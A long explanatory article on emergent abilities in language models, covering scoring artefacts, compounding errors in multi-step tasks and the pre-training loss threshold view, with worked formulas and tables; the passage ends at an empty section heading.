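# What makes emergent abilities appear in language models: pre-training loss, task difficulty, prompting and quantization

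## What is an emergent ability?

An emergent ability is one that stronger language models have and weaker ones lack, and whose appearance was not evident beforehand from the weaker models' test scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) is largely responsible for the term's current use. It collected tests on which small and medium-sized models do no better than guessing, while the largest models do much better. Predicting such a rise matters most for abilities that could do harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives autonomous hacking as an example.

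### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the words "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". During pre-training, the long first stage of training, a program runs the model over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers don't program rules of grammar or arithmetic into the model.

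Pre-training loss measures how badly the model predicts. For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Lower loss means better prediction. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6.

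Researchers measure a language model's scale by its number of parameters, the number of tokens it was trained on, or the number of operations used to train it (FLOP). GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. The three measures usually grow together, but not always. Wei and colleagues give the example of two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which took similar amounts of computation to train although Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

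Loss falls predictably with scale. Researchers fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the losses of small models and use it to estimate a larger model's loss before training it. The formula is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about the same percentage.

Loss does not measure how well a model does a particular task, so developers also test the finished model on downstream tasks such as translation, arithmetic or school examinations. Each task has a chance level, the score that random guessing would give. For MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, it is 25%. For adding two three-digit numbers, it is close to zero, because a random guess between 0 and 1,998 is right about once in 2,000 tries.

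### Three-digit addition

The standard example of an emergent ability comes from the GPT-3 experiments. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models of the same design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). For the addition test, they picked random pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 and asked for each sum in plain English. Every model got the same 2,000 problems, and an answer counted only if every digit was right.

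The main scores come from few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), for example, an addition prompt consists of the lines "15 + 85 = 100" and "65 + 12 = 77", followed by "43 + 90 =" for the model to complete. The examples are part of the text the model continues, and they do not change its parameters.

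In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues used the addition results to show how suddenly an ability can appear. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered under 1% of the sums correctly, the 13-billion-parameter model 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Later summaries often shorten the first figure to "1% at 6 billion". The table compares these scores with the same models' few-shot scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test that Brown and colleagues also ran.

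| Parameters | Three-digit addition | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | under 1% | 7% |
| 2.7 billion | under 1% | 42% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 58% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 71% |

A reader who saw only the first two rows could have guessed that a larger model would know more trivia, but would have had no basis for predicting how well it would do addition.

Memorisation alone looks like a poor explanation for the largest model's correct sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 addition problems and found 17 of them, though the search covered only two ways of writing a sum and could have missed others. They also noticed wrong answers in which the model had failed to carry a 1, which suggests calculation more than recall.

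This famous example includes no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and most of the rise happens in that thirteenfold gap. The scores could therefore reflect either a sudden jump or a steep but steady increase. They are also out of date. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a score of 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that require much more than one addition.

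Loss can fall smoothly while a single ability jumps, because loss is an average over everything a model predicts and a single task is a tiny part of that. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where one day is harder to predict than the average of a season. Suppose that one token in a million of the training text belongs to the answer to a sum. If the loss on those tokens fell from 5 (very poor prediction) to 0 (perfect prediction), the average loss would fall by 0.000005, which is too little to see on the curve.

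### The two parts of the definition

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They conclude that one cannot predict such an ability by simply extrapolating the smaller models' performance, which is a separate claim from the definition.

To check whether small models lack an ability, researchers can test whether the models score above chance. But this criterion alone is too broad. As CSET remarks, professional basketball players have abilities that they lacked at the age of five, which is unsurprising. Wei and colleagues do not count every ability that grows with scale. They exclude GPT-3's record score on TriviaQA because performance had improved smoothly with scale up to that score.

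Whether an ability is predictable depends on the forecasting method, so the "therefore" linking absence from small models to unpredictability is weaker than it seems. Scores near zero give no trend to extrapolate, but some other measurement on the same small models might still have helped predict the ability. Some researchers hold that the jumps come largely from all-or-nothing scoring and shrink under a finer score. Others hold that abilities appear once pre-training loss falls below a certain value. If either view is right, an ability can be absent from small models and still be predictable.

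The terms "smaller" and "larger" can also mislead, because the number of parameters needed for an ability depends on the model family and changes over time. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which Google's LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (175 billion) stay near chance, while PaLM, a later Google model, beats chance with 62 billion. They suspect that better training data and differences in design explain this, but nobody has run the experiment that would separate the two. Similarly, instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team later got it to work in a model with 11 billion. It is therefore safer to speak of weaker and stronger models than of small and large ones.

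Wei counted the published cases of emergent abilities in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. Of the 137 entries, 67 are tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests by many contributors, and 51 are single subjects of MMLU. Another twelve are techniques, rather than tasks, that help only in models above a certain size. Counting MMLU as one entry would reduce the total to 87. The list does show that emergent abilities turn up often, but the total depends a good deal on how the tests are divided into entries.

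Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, propose a stricter definition. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers have identified a mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour and is simpler than all the parameters together, much as pressure and flow describe a liquid without an account of each molecule. No test score can satisfy this definition. Berti and colleagues adopt it and find that most of the 137 abilities have not been tested against it.

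### Three reasons for a score at chance level

Both parts of Wei and colleagues' definition rest on test scores, and a score at chance level is ambiguous.

The model may really lack the ability, which is the natural explanation for the smaller GPT-3 models' poor arithmetic. Even then, it is easy to misjudge what the model needs. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's design and proposed building a different kind of model. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that design change.

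A model may also have an ability that the prompt does not bring out. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, the model must recover a word that has stray punctuation between its letters. The largest GPT-3 solves 8% of these when the prompt contains only an instruction, 45% with one solved example and 67% with many. On three-digit addition, the same model scores 34.2% with no examples, according to the results collected in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), and 80% with them. The parameters are the same in every case, so a tester who tried only the instruction would have badly underestimated the model.

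It is less clear whether the examples help the model recognise a task it can already perform, or whether it learns the task from them while reading the prompt. Brown and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for the scrambled words, which are too artificial to be common in training text. If they are right, saying that the model has the ability partly means that it can learn the ability from a prompt.

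The remaining possibility is that the test cannot register what the model does. Under exact match, a score that counts an answer only if all of it is right, a reply of 823 to a sum that makes 824 earns as little as a reply of "banana". Wei and colleagues checked six BIG-Bench tasks for this. In small models whose scores hovered near chance, the probability of the right answer was already rising with scale. The models were getting better and the scores did not show it. (The authors add that this neither explains the later jump nor tells anyone where to expect it.)

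A low score alone does not distinguish between these cases. CSET concludes that evaluations can generally show that a capability is present, but not that it is absent.

Berti and colleagues review four factors other than scale that affect whether an ability appears: pre-training loss, task difficulty, prompting and quantization. These factors relate to different reasons for a low score. Pre-training loss measures how much the model has learned from its training text, so it relates to whether the model has the ability at all.

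Harder tasks require more ability, and they often have longer answers, which give the model more chances to make an error that fails exact match. GPT-3's addition scores reflect both effects but don't show how much each contributes. The largest model got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit ones, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about 9% of five-digit ones.

Prompting mainly affects whether a model shows an ability it already has. Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, complicates this because the model can use the written steps as working space. It may then solve problems that it could not solve when answering directly. Whether to say the prompt revealed an ability or supplied part of it is partly a matter of taste.

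Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, often after training has finished. Going from 16 bits to 4, for example, reduces the possible values for each number from 65,536 to 16. This rounding can damage an ability that the original model had. If a quantized model scores at chance, its pre-training may still have produced the ability, and only a test of the original model will show whether it did.

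## How much of a jump comes from scoring and from the number of steps?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that exact match and similar scoring rules account for many of the published emergent abilities. In their view, models improve smoothly with scale, and the jump comes from how researchers score their answers.

The argument starts from the loss. Suppose that the loss on the tokens of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p that a model gives to each right token then rises smoothly too, because p = e^(−loss). If an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, then

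probability that the whole answer is right ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

If token errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 on a ten-token answer removes three wrong tokens on average and adds 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes only another 1.5 wrong tokens but adds 49 points.

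The same arithmetic applies across model sizes. Suppose every tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss per token. If a model with a loss of 0.8 gets a ten-token answer right 0.03% of the time, a model a thousand times larger, with a loss of 0.1, gets it right 37% of the time.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is often a single letter. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If there are two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 0.30 to 0.49 still scores 0, and at 0.51 it scores 1. The Brier score is continuous, so it reflects smaller improvements. With two options, it is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right one, so it falls from 0.49 to 0.26 and then 0.24 in this example (lower is better).

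### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew. When the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved steadily instead. Four models are few to support a claim of smooth improvement, though, and none has between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

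The older results on three-digit addition give a rough estimate of how much exact match contributed to the jump. Most of the answers have three or four digits, so if errors are independent, the rise from 8% to 80% between the two largest GPT-3 models corresponds to a rise in accuracy per digit from about 50% to about 94%. For the models below 6 billion parameters, accuracy per digit would have been below about 30%. Exact match therefore turned a less than twofold rise into a tenfold one. But going from half the digits right to nearly all of them is still a large improvement, and anyone trying to forecast it would have to explain it.

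Small test sets make a jump look sharper. On 2,000 problems, the lowest score above zero is 0.05%, so a model that is right once in 10,000 tries will usually score nothing. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems, all four models did better than chance on both arithmetic tasks, and exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. (Sampling many answers to each question is another way to measure such tiny success rates.)

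The researchers could not run queries on most other published models, so they used published BIG-Bench results. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they calculated an "emergence score", which is the rise from the lowest to the highest result divided by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed signs of emergence. Exact match and the multiple-choice score accounted for over 92% of the cases in Wei's hand-made list. For the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score instead.

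The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use the two metrics. If most do, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that a few jumps may appear by chance, because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is about a million).

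Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody they knew of had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped. Scores also jumped for networks that classify handwritten characters when a point required getting every character in a set right. These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but not that scoring created the jumps in language models.

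### Objections to the scoring explanation

Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The right answer to 4,237 + 5,487 is 9,724. The answers 9,725 and 1,724 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 8,000. Partial credit can also reward something other than the ability being tested. A model can get the last digit of a sum right without being able to carry, because that digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Smooth improvement in edit distance might partly come from such shortcuts. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that considering a metric's mathematical form is not enough, and that one also has to ask whether the metric reflects mastery of the task.

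Another objection is that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results from the larger test sets on a logarithmic vertical axis, where a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% takes up as much height as a rise from 10% to 100%. The plot is good evidence that the small models' accuracy is above zero. But as Berti and colleagues object, a curve that looks gradual on it can still be a steep jump in percentage points. They also question the count of 5 metrics out of 39, since it depends on how high an emergence score has to be before it counts.

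Some tasks jump even under metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues partly explain this by noting that some of these metrics aren't smooth. BLEU, a common score for translations, measures the share of an answer's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that appear in a reference text, then multiplies the four results and takes a root. If any result is zero, the whole score is zero, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, BLEU fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%.

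That reply does not work for the Brier score, because *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) still found a threshold on MMLU when using it. It also does not cover *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly together.

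In an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper makes a weaker claim. It says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, that others may be real, and that nothing in it shows that language models cannot have them.

### Tasks with many steps

All-or-nothing scoring is right for some tasks. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps of a break-in has not broken in, and a long calculation with one mistake in the middle usually gives a wrong result. For these tasks, a jump in p^L, where p is the chance of getting a step right and L is the number of steps, is a jump in what the model can accomplish. A smoother metric would change only what the tester sees.

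One can turn the formula around and ask how many steps a model completes without error half of the time:

number of steps = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. On a test of single steps, that improvement is only 0.9 percentage points.

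*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. To go from 10 steps to 20, a model has to raise its accuracy per step from 93.3% to 96.6%. To go from 20 to 40, it only has to reach 98.3%. The length of task that a model can complete could therefore keep doubling while its gains on short tests shrink.

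The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. Dependence between errors can make the true accuracy higher or lower than the formula predicts. Suppose a model gets all ten tokens right on half of the problems and all ten wrong on the other half, perhaps because it has learned one method but not another. Its accuracy per token is 50%, so the formula predicts that 0.1% of whole answers are right, when in fact 50% are.

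GPT-3's arithmetic departs from the formula the other way. An accuracy of about 94% per digit, which fits the largest model's score on three-digit sums, would give about 75% on four-digit sums. The model got about a quarter of them right. The extra digit explains only a small part of the drop, so each digit of a longer sum seems to be harder to get right. (GPT-3's tokens don't correspond exactly to digits, which makes this a rough check.)

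Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure means the model made a mistake in carrying out the plan it was given.

All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, which have 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first step almost perfectly right, except for the two with 4 billion. But even the best model, the 32-billion Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model that was right 99% of the time on every turn, with independent errors, would not have reached that point until turn 69, so accuracy was falling from turn to turn. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though there was little room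 for improvement on the first step.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so part of the decline comes from the length of the text. When they inserted mistakes, accuracy fell further, and it fell more as they inserted more. They call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that pre-training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began, so after many wrong sums it is likely to produce another. In models with over 200 billion parameters, the length of the text had almost no effect on accuracy, but the models still made more mistakes after seeing their own.

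Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought without being asked, behaved differently. With its reasoning switched on, Qwen3 was as accurate at turn 100 after a wholly wrong history as after a correct one. The training may have made it favor the right answer over a likely continuation. Another possible explanation is that it works out each turn without access to its earlier reasoning. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting the history helps ordinary models too, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

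They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could do no more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, accuracy per step would be about 99.81% for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5. A test of single additions would show almost no difference between these two models, although GPT-5 can do tasks 18 times as long.

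This task is artificial, and it is made easier by the fact that the order of the additions doesn't matter, so a model can in principle do many of them in parallel. It is too strict in another way, because programmers find and fix their own bugs, and a model that can do the same will get further than its error rate suggests. The formula is therefore a poor guide to exactly how many steps a model will manage on real work, but it explains why a small gain in reliability can make a long task feasible.

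### Tasks that combine skills

A task can also be hard because it needs several different skills at once. Suppose it needs five, and a model applies each one correctly with the same probability, independently of the others. At 50% per skill the model succeeds on 3% of tries, at 70% on 17%, and at 90% on 59%. Even if each skill improves gradually, the model rarely succeeds until all of them are good. One weak skill is enough to keep the success rate low. With four skills at 99% and the fifth at 10%, the model succeeds on fewer than 10% of tries.

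In the dictionary task, for example, models have to look up a number and add it to a total. Sinha and colleagues found that they were much more accurate at either operation alone than at the two together.

The skills themselves may arrive suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and others that language breaks down into many separate subtasks, or "quanta", which a network either has or has not learned. Larger networks can learn more of them. A task that needs several quanta would become possible when the network learns the last one, and the jump would be real under any metric that measures success at the task. Schaeffer and colleagues call the idea interesting but leave it open.

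If the skills a task combines improve gradually, testing each one separately should give some warning before the combined ability appears. If each skill is all or nothing, separate tests can still show how many are missing, but not when the last one will appear. In both cases the tester needs to know which skills the task requires, and that list may be hard to draw up for something like autonomous hacking.

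### Gradual curves across public models

Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, looked for jumps in 1,186 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public database of test results. The models ranged from 10 million to 180 billion parameters, and each had scores on six tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. For each test, the researchers fitted a smooth curve of score against parameter count. They report that the curves have no flat stretch at the start, and conclude that the abilities do not emerge suddenly. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang again found gradual curves in 2025, using a second set of 4,569 models.

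The leaderboard records ordinary accuracy, so these curves are gradual without any change of metric, which adds to the argument about scoring. But in the 2024 results, MMLU scores did not rise at all among the smallest fifth of the models, those with up to 1.3 billion parameters. This flat stretch fits Wei and colleagues' description of emergence.

Pooling many kinds of model could also turn jumps into a slope. *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) proposes that model families differ in how efficiently they convert training computation into capabilities. If so, each family would acquire an ability at a different size. If ten families' scores jumped from 0 to 100, the first at 1 billion parameters, the second at 2 billion, and so on up to 10 billion, the average would rise by 10 points per billion parameters, although no single model would score anything between 0 and 100. Sun and colleagues'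 main analysis allows for some types of network scoring higher than others overall, but it fits the same curve to all of them. Fitting a smooth curve would also make a real jump look gradual.

The sample is less varied than its size suggests. About 63% of the models are fine-tuned versions of existing ones, 54% share the Llama design, and a fifth have between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters. Adding more models of nearly the same size does not help locate a jump between sizes. Averages can also hide a split among models of one design. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which training runs that differed only in random seed ended in two clusters of scores.

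The tests are also short, so this evidence largely lacks the long tasks where compounding errors should produce the steepest rises. The leaderboard's second version had stopped taking submissions by March 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's creators considered it obsolete because its six benchmarks do not assess newer reasoning and agentic abilities.

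## Do abilities appear at a particular pre-training loss?

Two models with the same number of parameters can have learned very different amounts, because one may have trained on far more text. Pre-training loss reflects both model size and the amount of training text, so scores that look scattered when plotted against parameters might line up when plotted against loss. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*.

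Models with the same pre-training loss may still score differently on a task. A model's score depends on ℓ, its loss on the right answers to that task, which can differ from its average loss on the training text. For example, a model can have a low average loss because it predicts web pages well, but still have a high ℓ on algebra. If the training text contained nothing like the question, ℓ also depends on how well the model generalises, which may vary with its size.

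### Models with equal loss

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, the first two on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. All three had the same architecture, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and training text, which was four-fifths English and one-fifth Chinese. The researchers saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints, roughly 200 in total, on six English tasks and six similar Chinese ones.

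On each task, all three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, the models' TriviaQA scores were indistinguishable. When the researchers plotted the scores against training computation instead, the models followed separate curves on most tasks.

The table gives the correlations between loss and score. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's measures how consistently the score rises as the loss falls, whatever the shape of the curve. For both, −1 means a perfect negative relationship.

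| Task | What it tests | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | −0.994 | −0.996 |
| NLPCC-KBQA (Chinese) | general knowledge | −0.982 | −0.984 |
| HellaSwag | choosing what happens next | −0.994 | −0.996 |
| ClozeT (Chinese) | choosing what happens next | −0.985 | −0.986 |
| RACE | questions about a passage | −0.963 | −0.977 |
| C3 (Chinese) | questions about a passage | −0.993 | −0.988 |
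| WinoGrande | what a pronoun refers to | −0.988 | −0.978 |
| CLUEWSC (Chinese) | what a pronoun refers to | −0.972 | −0.947 |
| MMLU | examinations | −0.903 | −0.804 |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | examinations | −0.884 | −0.831 |
| GSM8K | school word problems | −0.874 | −0.975 |
| GSM8K-Chinese | school word problems | −0.829 | −0.948 |

Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, near the end of training, and this improves the model further. A checkpoint from the middle of a run lacks this improvement, so Du and colleagues trained another 28 models from scratch, each with a learning-rate schedule that ended at its own number of tokens. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Models with about the same loss again got about the same scores.

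Du and colleagues also checked two families of models that they had not trained. For Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, they took losses and scores on six tasks from the published plots. For each task, most points fell on one curve. The exceptions came from the 65-billion-parameter model during the first 10% of its training, when its loss was above 1.8 and it did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that Meta smoothed either the losses or the scores before plotting them. Smoothed scores could explain the gap, because they lag behind rising scores, but smoothed losses would have made the model look better than it was. For Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, the points fell on one curve for each of the six tasks tested.

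Later experiments varied more than size and training length. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used over 6,000 checkpoints to compare models with different architectures, tokenizers, sizes, optimizer settings or training text. Only changing the training text had a large effect on how a model's loss on general text related to its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Even Mamba models, which are not transformers (the usual design for language models), stayed close to the curve for transformers. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for scores on six multiple-choice tests, using models with 4 to 268 million parameters, though its curves are noisy and some do not rise steadily. The next section discusses other studies that found models with equal loss but unequal abilities.

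### The bend at a loss of 2.2

On the first eight tasks in the table, scores improved from the earliest checkpoints onward. On MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and GSM8K-Chinese, all three models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2.

As loss fell below 2.2, scores on these four tasks climbed gradually, so the curve bends at that point rather than jumping. A model with a loss of 2.19 is therefore barely better at MMLU than one with a loss of 2.21. A developer who tested only a few models, with losses far apart, could easily conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

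The other eight tasks must have had a flat stretch too. An untrained model that gives equal probability to each of the 65,000 tokens in the vocabulary has a loss of about 11 and cannot answer trivia questions. The models had already passed that stretch by the first checkpoint, after 43 billion tokens. Both groups of tasks may therefore have a threshold, but at different losses.

Du and colleagues think that difficulty explains the difference. RACE and MMLU both consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and the prompts for both included solved examples. But the answers to RACE questions are in the passage, while MMLU requires knowledge from school, university and professional courses. Their explanation is a plausible guess, but they did not measure difficulty separately from the models' scores. A later section covers whether the MMLU threshold comes partly from the answer format.

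There is less evidence for the threshold than for the finding about equal loss. All 28 smaller models stayed near chance on the four hard tasks, so they provide evidence for the flat part of the curve but not the rise. Pythia's largest model does no better than chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta published no curves for LLaMA on either. The evidence for the rise therefore comes from the three large training runs. Du and colleagues also found similar bends in the curves for those models on three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent.

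*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) provides evidence from a very different setting. It trained small networks of several sizes to recall number sequences seen earlier in the input. Larger networks learned this from fewer examples, but every size began to resume a recalled sequence at a loss of about 0.065. The ability to continue such a sequence also began to appear at the same loss in every size, slightly above 0.1. These two related abilities had different thresholds, which makes it more surprising that Du and colleagues' four tasks share a single threshold.

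### Finer scoring and the bend

If all-or-nothing scoring caused the flat stretch, a continuous metric should remove it. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two such metrics. The first, the probability the model gives to the correct option, began to rise only when the loss had fallen to about 2.2.

The second is the Brier score, which did improve before the threshold. With four options, their version adds up four squared gaps: the gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, and the gap between 0 and the probability of each wrong one. Lower is better. Consider two models that ignore the question:

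- One always gives option A a probability of 1. It scores 0 when A is right, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1² + 1² = 2 otherwise, so its average is 1.5.
- The other gives every option a probability of 0.25. It always scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model that stops guessing confidently and instead spreads its probability evenly across the answers halves its Brier score without gaining any knowledge. On this test, a score therefore shows ability only when it is below 0.75, and the models did not score that low until their loss fell below the threshold.

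Du and colleagues use the same argument against Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. The published scores look too low to be sums over all options, so Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided them by the number of options. Chance level would then be 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and 0.16 for five, and only the largest LaMDA model would beat it. If they are right, the smooth curves show smaller models becoming less overconfident while still guessing.

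A similar problem affects the loss on the correct answer, another continuous measure. Du and colleagues cite work by Mengzhou Xia and others in which this loss fell smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But the loss on the wrong options also fell, and the two separated only near the end of training. A model can learn what answers to such questions look like before it learns which one is right. Similarly, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a Mamba model that never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, although its loss on the correct answers followed a smooth curve.

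These checks cover only the two examinations, so scoring could still explain much of the flat stretch on GSM8K, where a model has to write out a solution of several steps and gets credit only if the final number is right. The correlations give some support to this idea. If GSM8K scores were flat above a loss of 2.2, the order of those checkpoints would be mostly random, and Spearman's coefficient should be weaker, as it is for MMLU (−0.804). But for GSM8K it is −0.975, about as strong as for RACE, so accuracy may have been rising all along by amounts too small to see on the plot.

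### From a loss threshold to a model size

Du and colleagues propose to define emergence by loss. An ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower pre-training loss have it. They rescale each score so that chance level is 0, and write it as a function of the loss L:

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here η is the loss threshold, and f rises as L falls. The formula permits a leap at η as well as a bend.

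This definition can explain why abilities seemed to appear at a certain number of parameters. If developers train models of different sizes N on the same number of tokens, a scaling law gives the loss:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that much text, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. A model crosses the threshold when L(N) < η, so:

(N₀/N)^α < η − L∞

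N₀/N < (η − L∞)^(1/α)

N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The score stays at chance until the model has enough parameters to bring its pre-training loss down to the threshold η, and it rises as the model grows beyond that size. If there is so little training text that L∞, the loss the model approaches as parameters are added, is above η, no number of parameters is enough.

The critical size also depends on the number of training tokens. DeepMind's 2022 paper on Chinchilla gives a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

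L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Setting L to 2.2 and solving for D gives the number of tokens that a model of each size needs. The last column uses the usual estimate that training takes 6 × N × D operations.

| Parameters | Tokens needed to reach 2.2 | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 44 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 1 billion | 1.6 trillion | 9.9 × 10²¹ |
| 3 billion | 243 billion | 4.4 × 10²¹ |
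| 10 billion | 93 billion | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 70 billion | 45 billion | 1.9 × 10²² |

For the 1-billion-parameter model, the parameter term is 406.4/1,148 = 0.354. That leaves 2.2 − 1.69 − 0.354 = 0.156 for the data term, so D^0.28 has to be 410.7/0.156, or about 2,630, and D is about 1.6 trillion tokens. The 10-billion-parameter model needs a seventeenth as many. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 340 million parameters would never reach a loss of 2.2, no matter how much text it was trained on.

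If every developer trained on 300 billion tokens, the critical size would be about 2.5 billion parameters, and with 1 trillion tokens it would be about 1.2 billion. The size at which an ability appears would therefore fall as developers trained on more tokens, even if the loss threshold stayed the same. This may partly explain why newer models often acquire an ability at a smaller size than older ones did.

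These numbers only illustrate the trade-off between parameters and tokens. DeepMind fitted the constants using its own training text and tokenizer, while Du and colleagues found the threshold of 2.2 using theirs. The constants are also uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that DeepMind's paper rounded them so heavily that predictions from them are substantially biased. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the formula to 217 of DeepMind's training runs. With those constants, a 10-billion-parameter model needs about 85 billion tokens, which is close to the figure above, but a 1-billion-parameter model never reaches a loss of 2.2.

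### Comparing losses between model families

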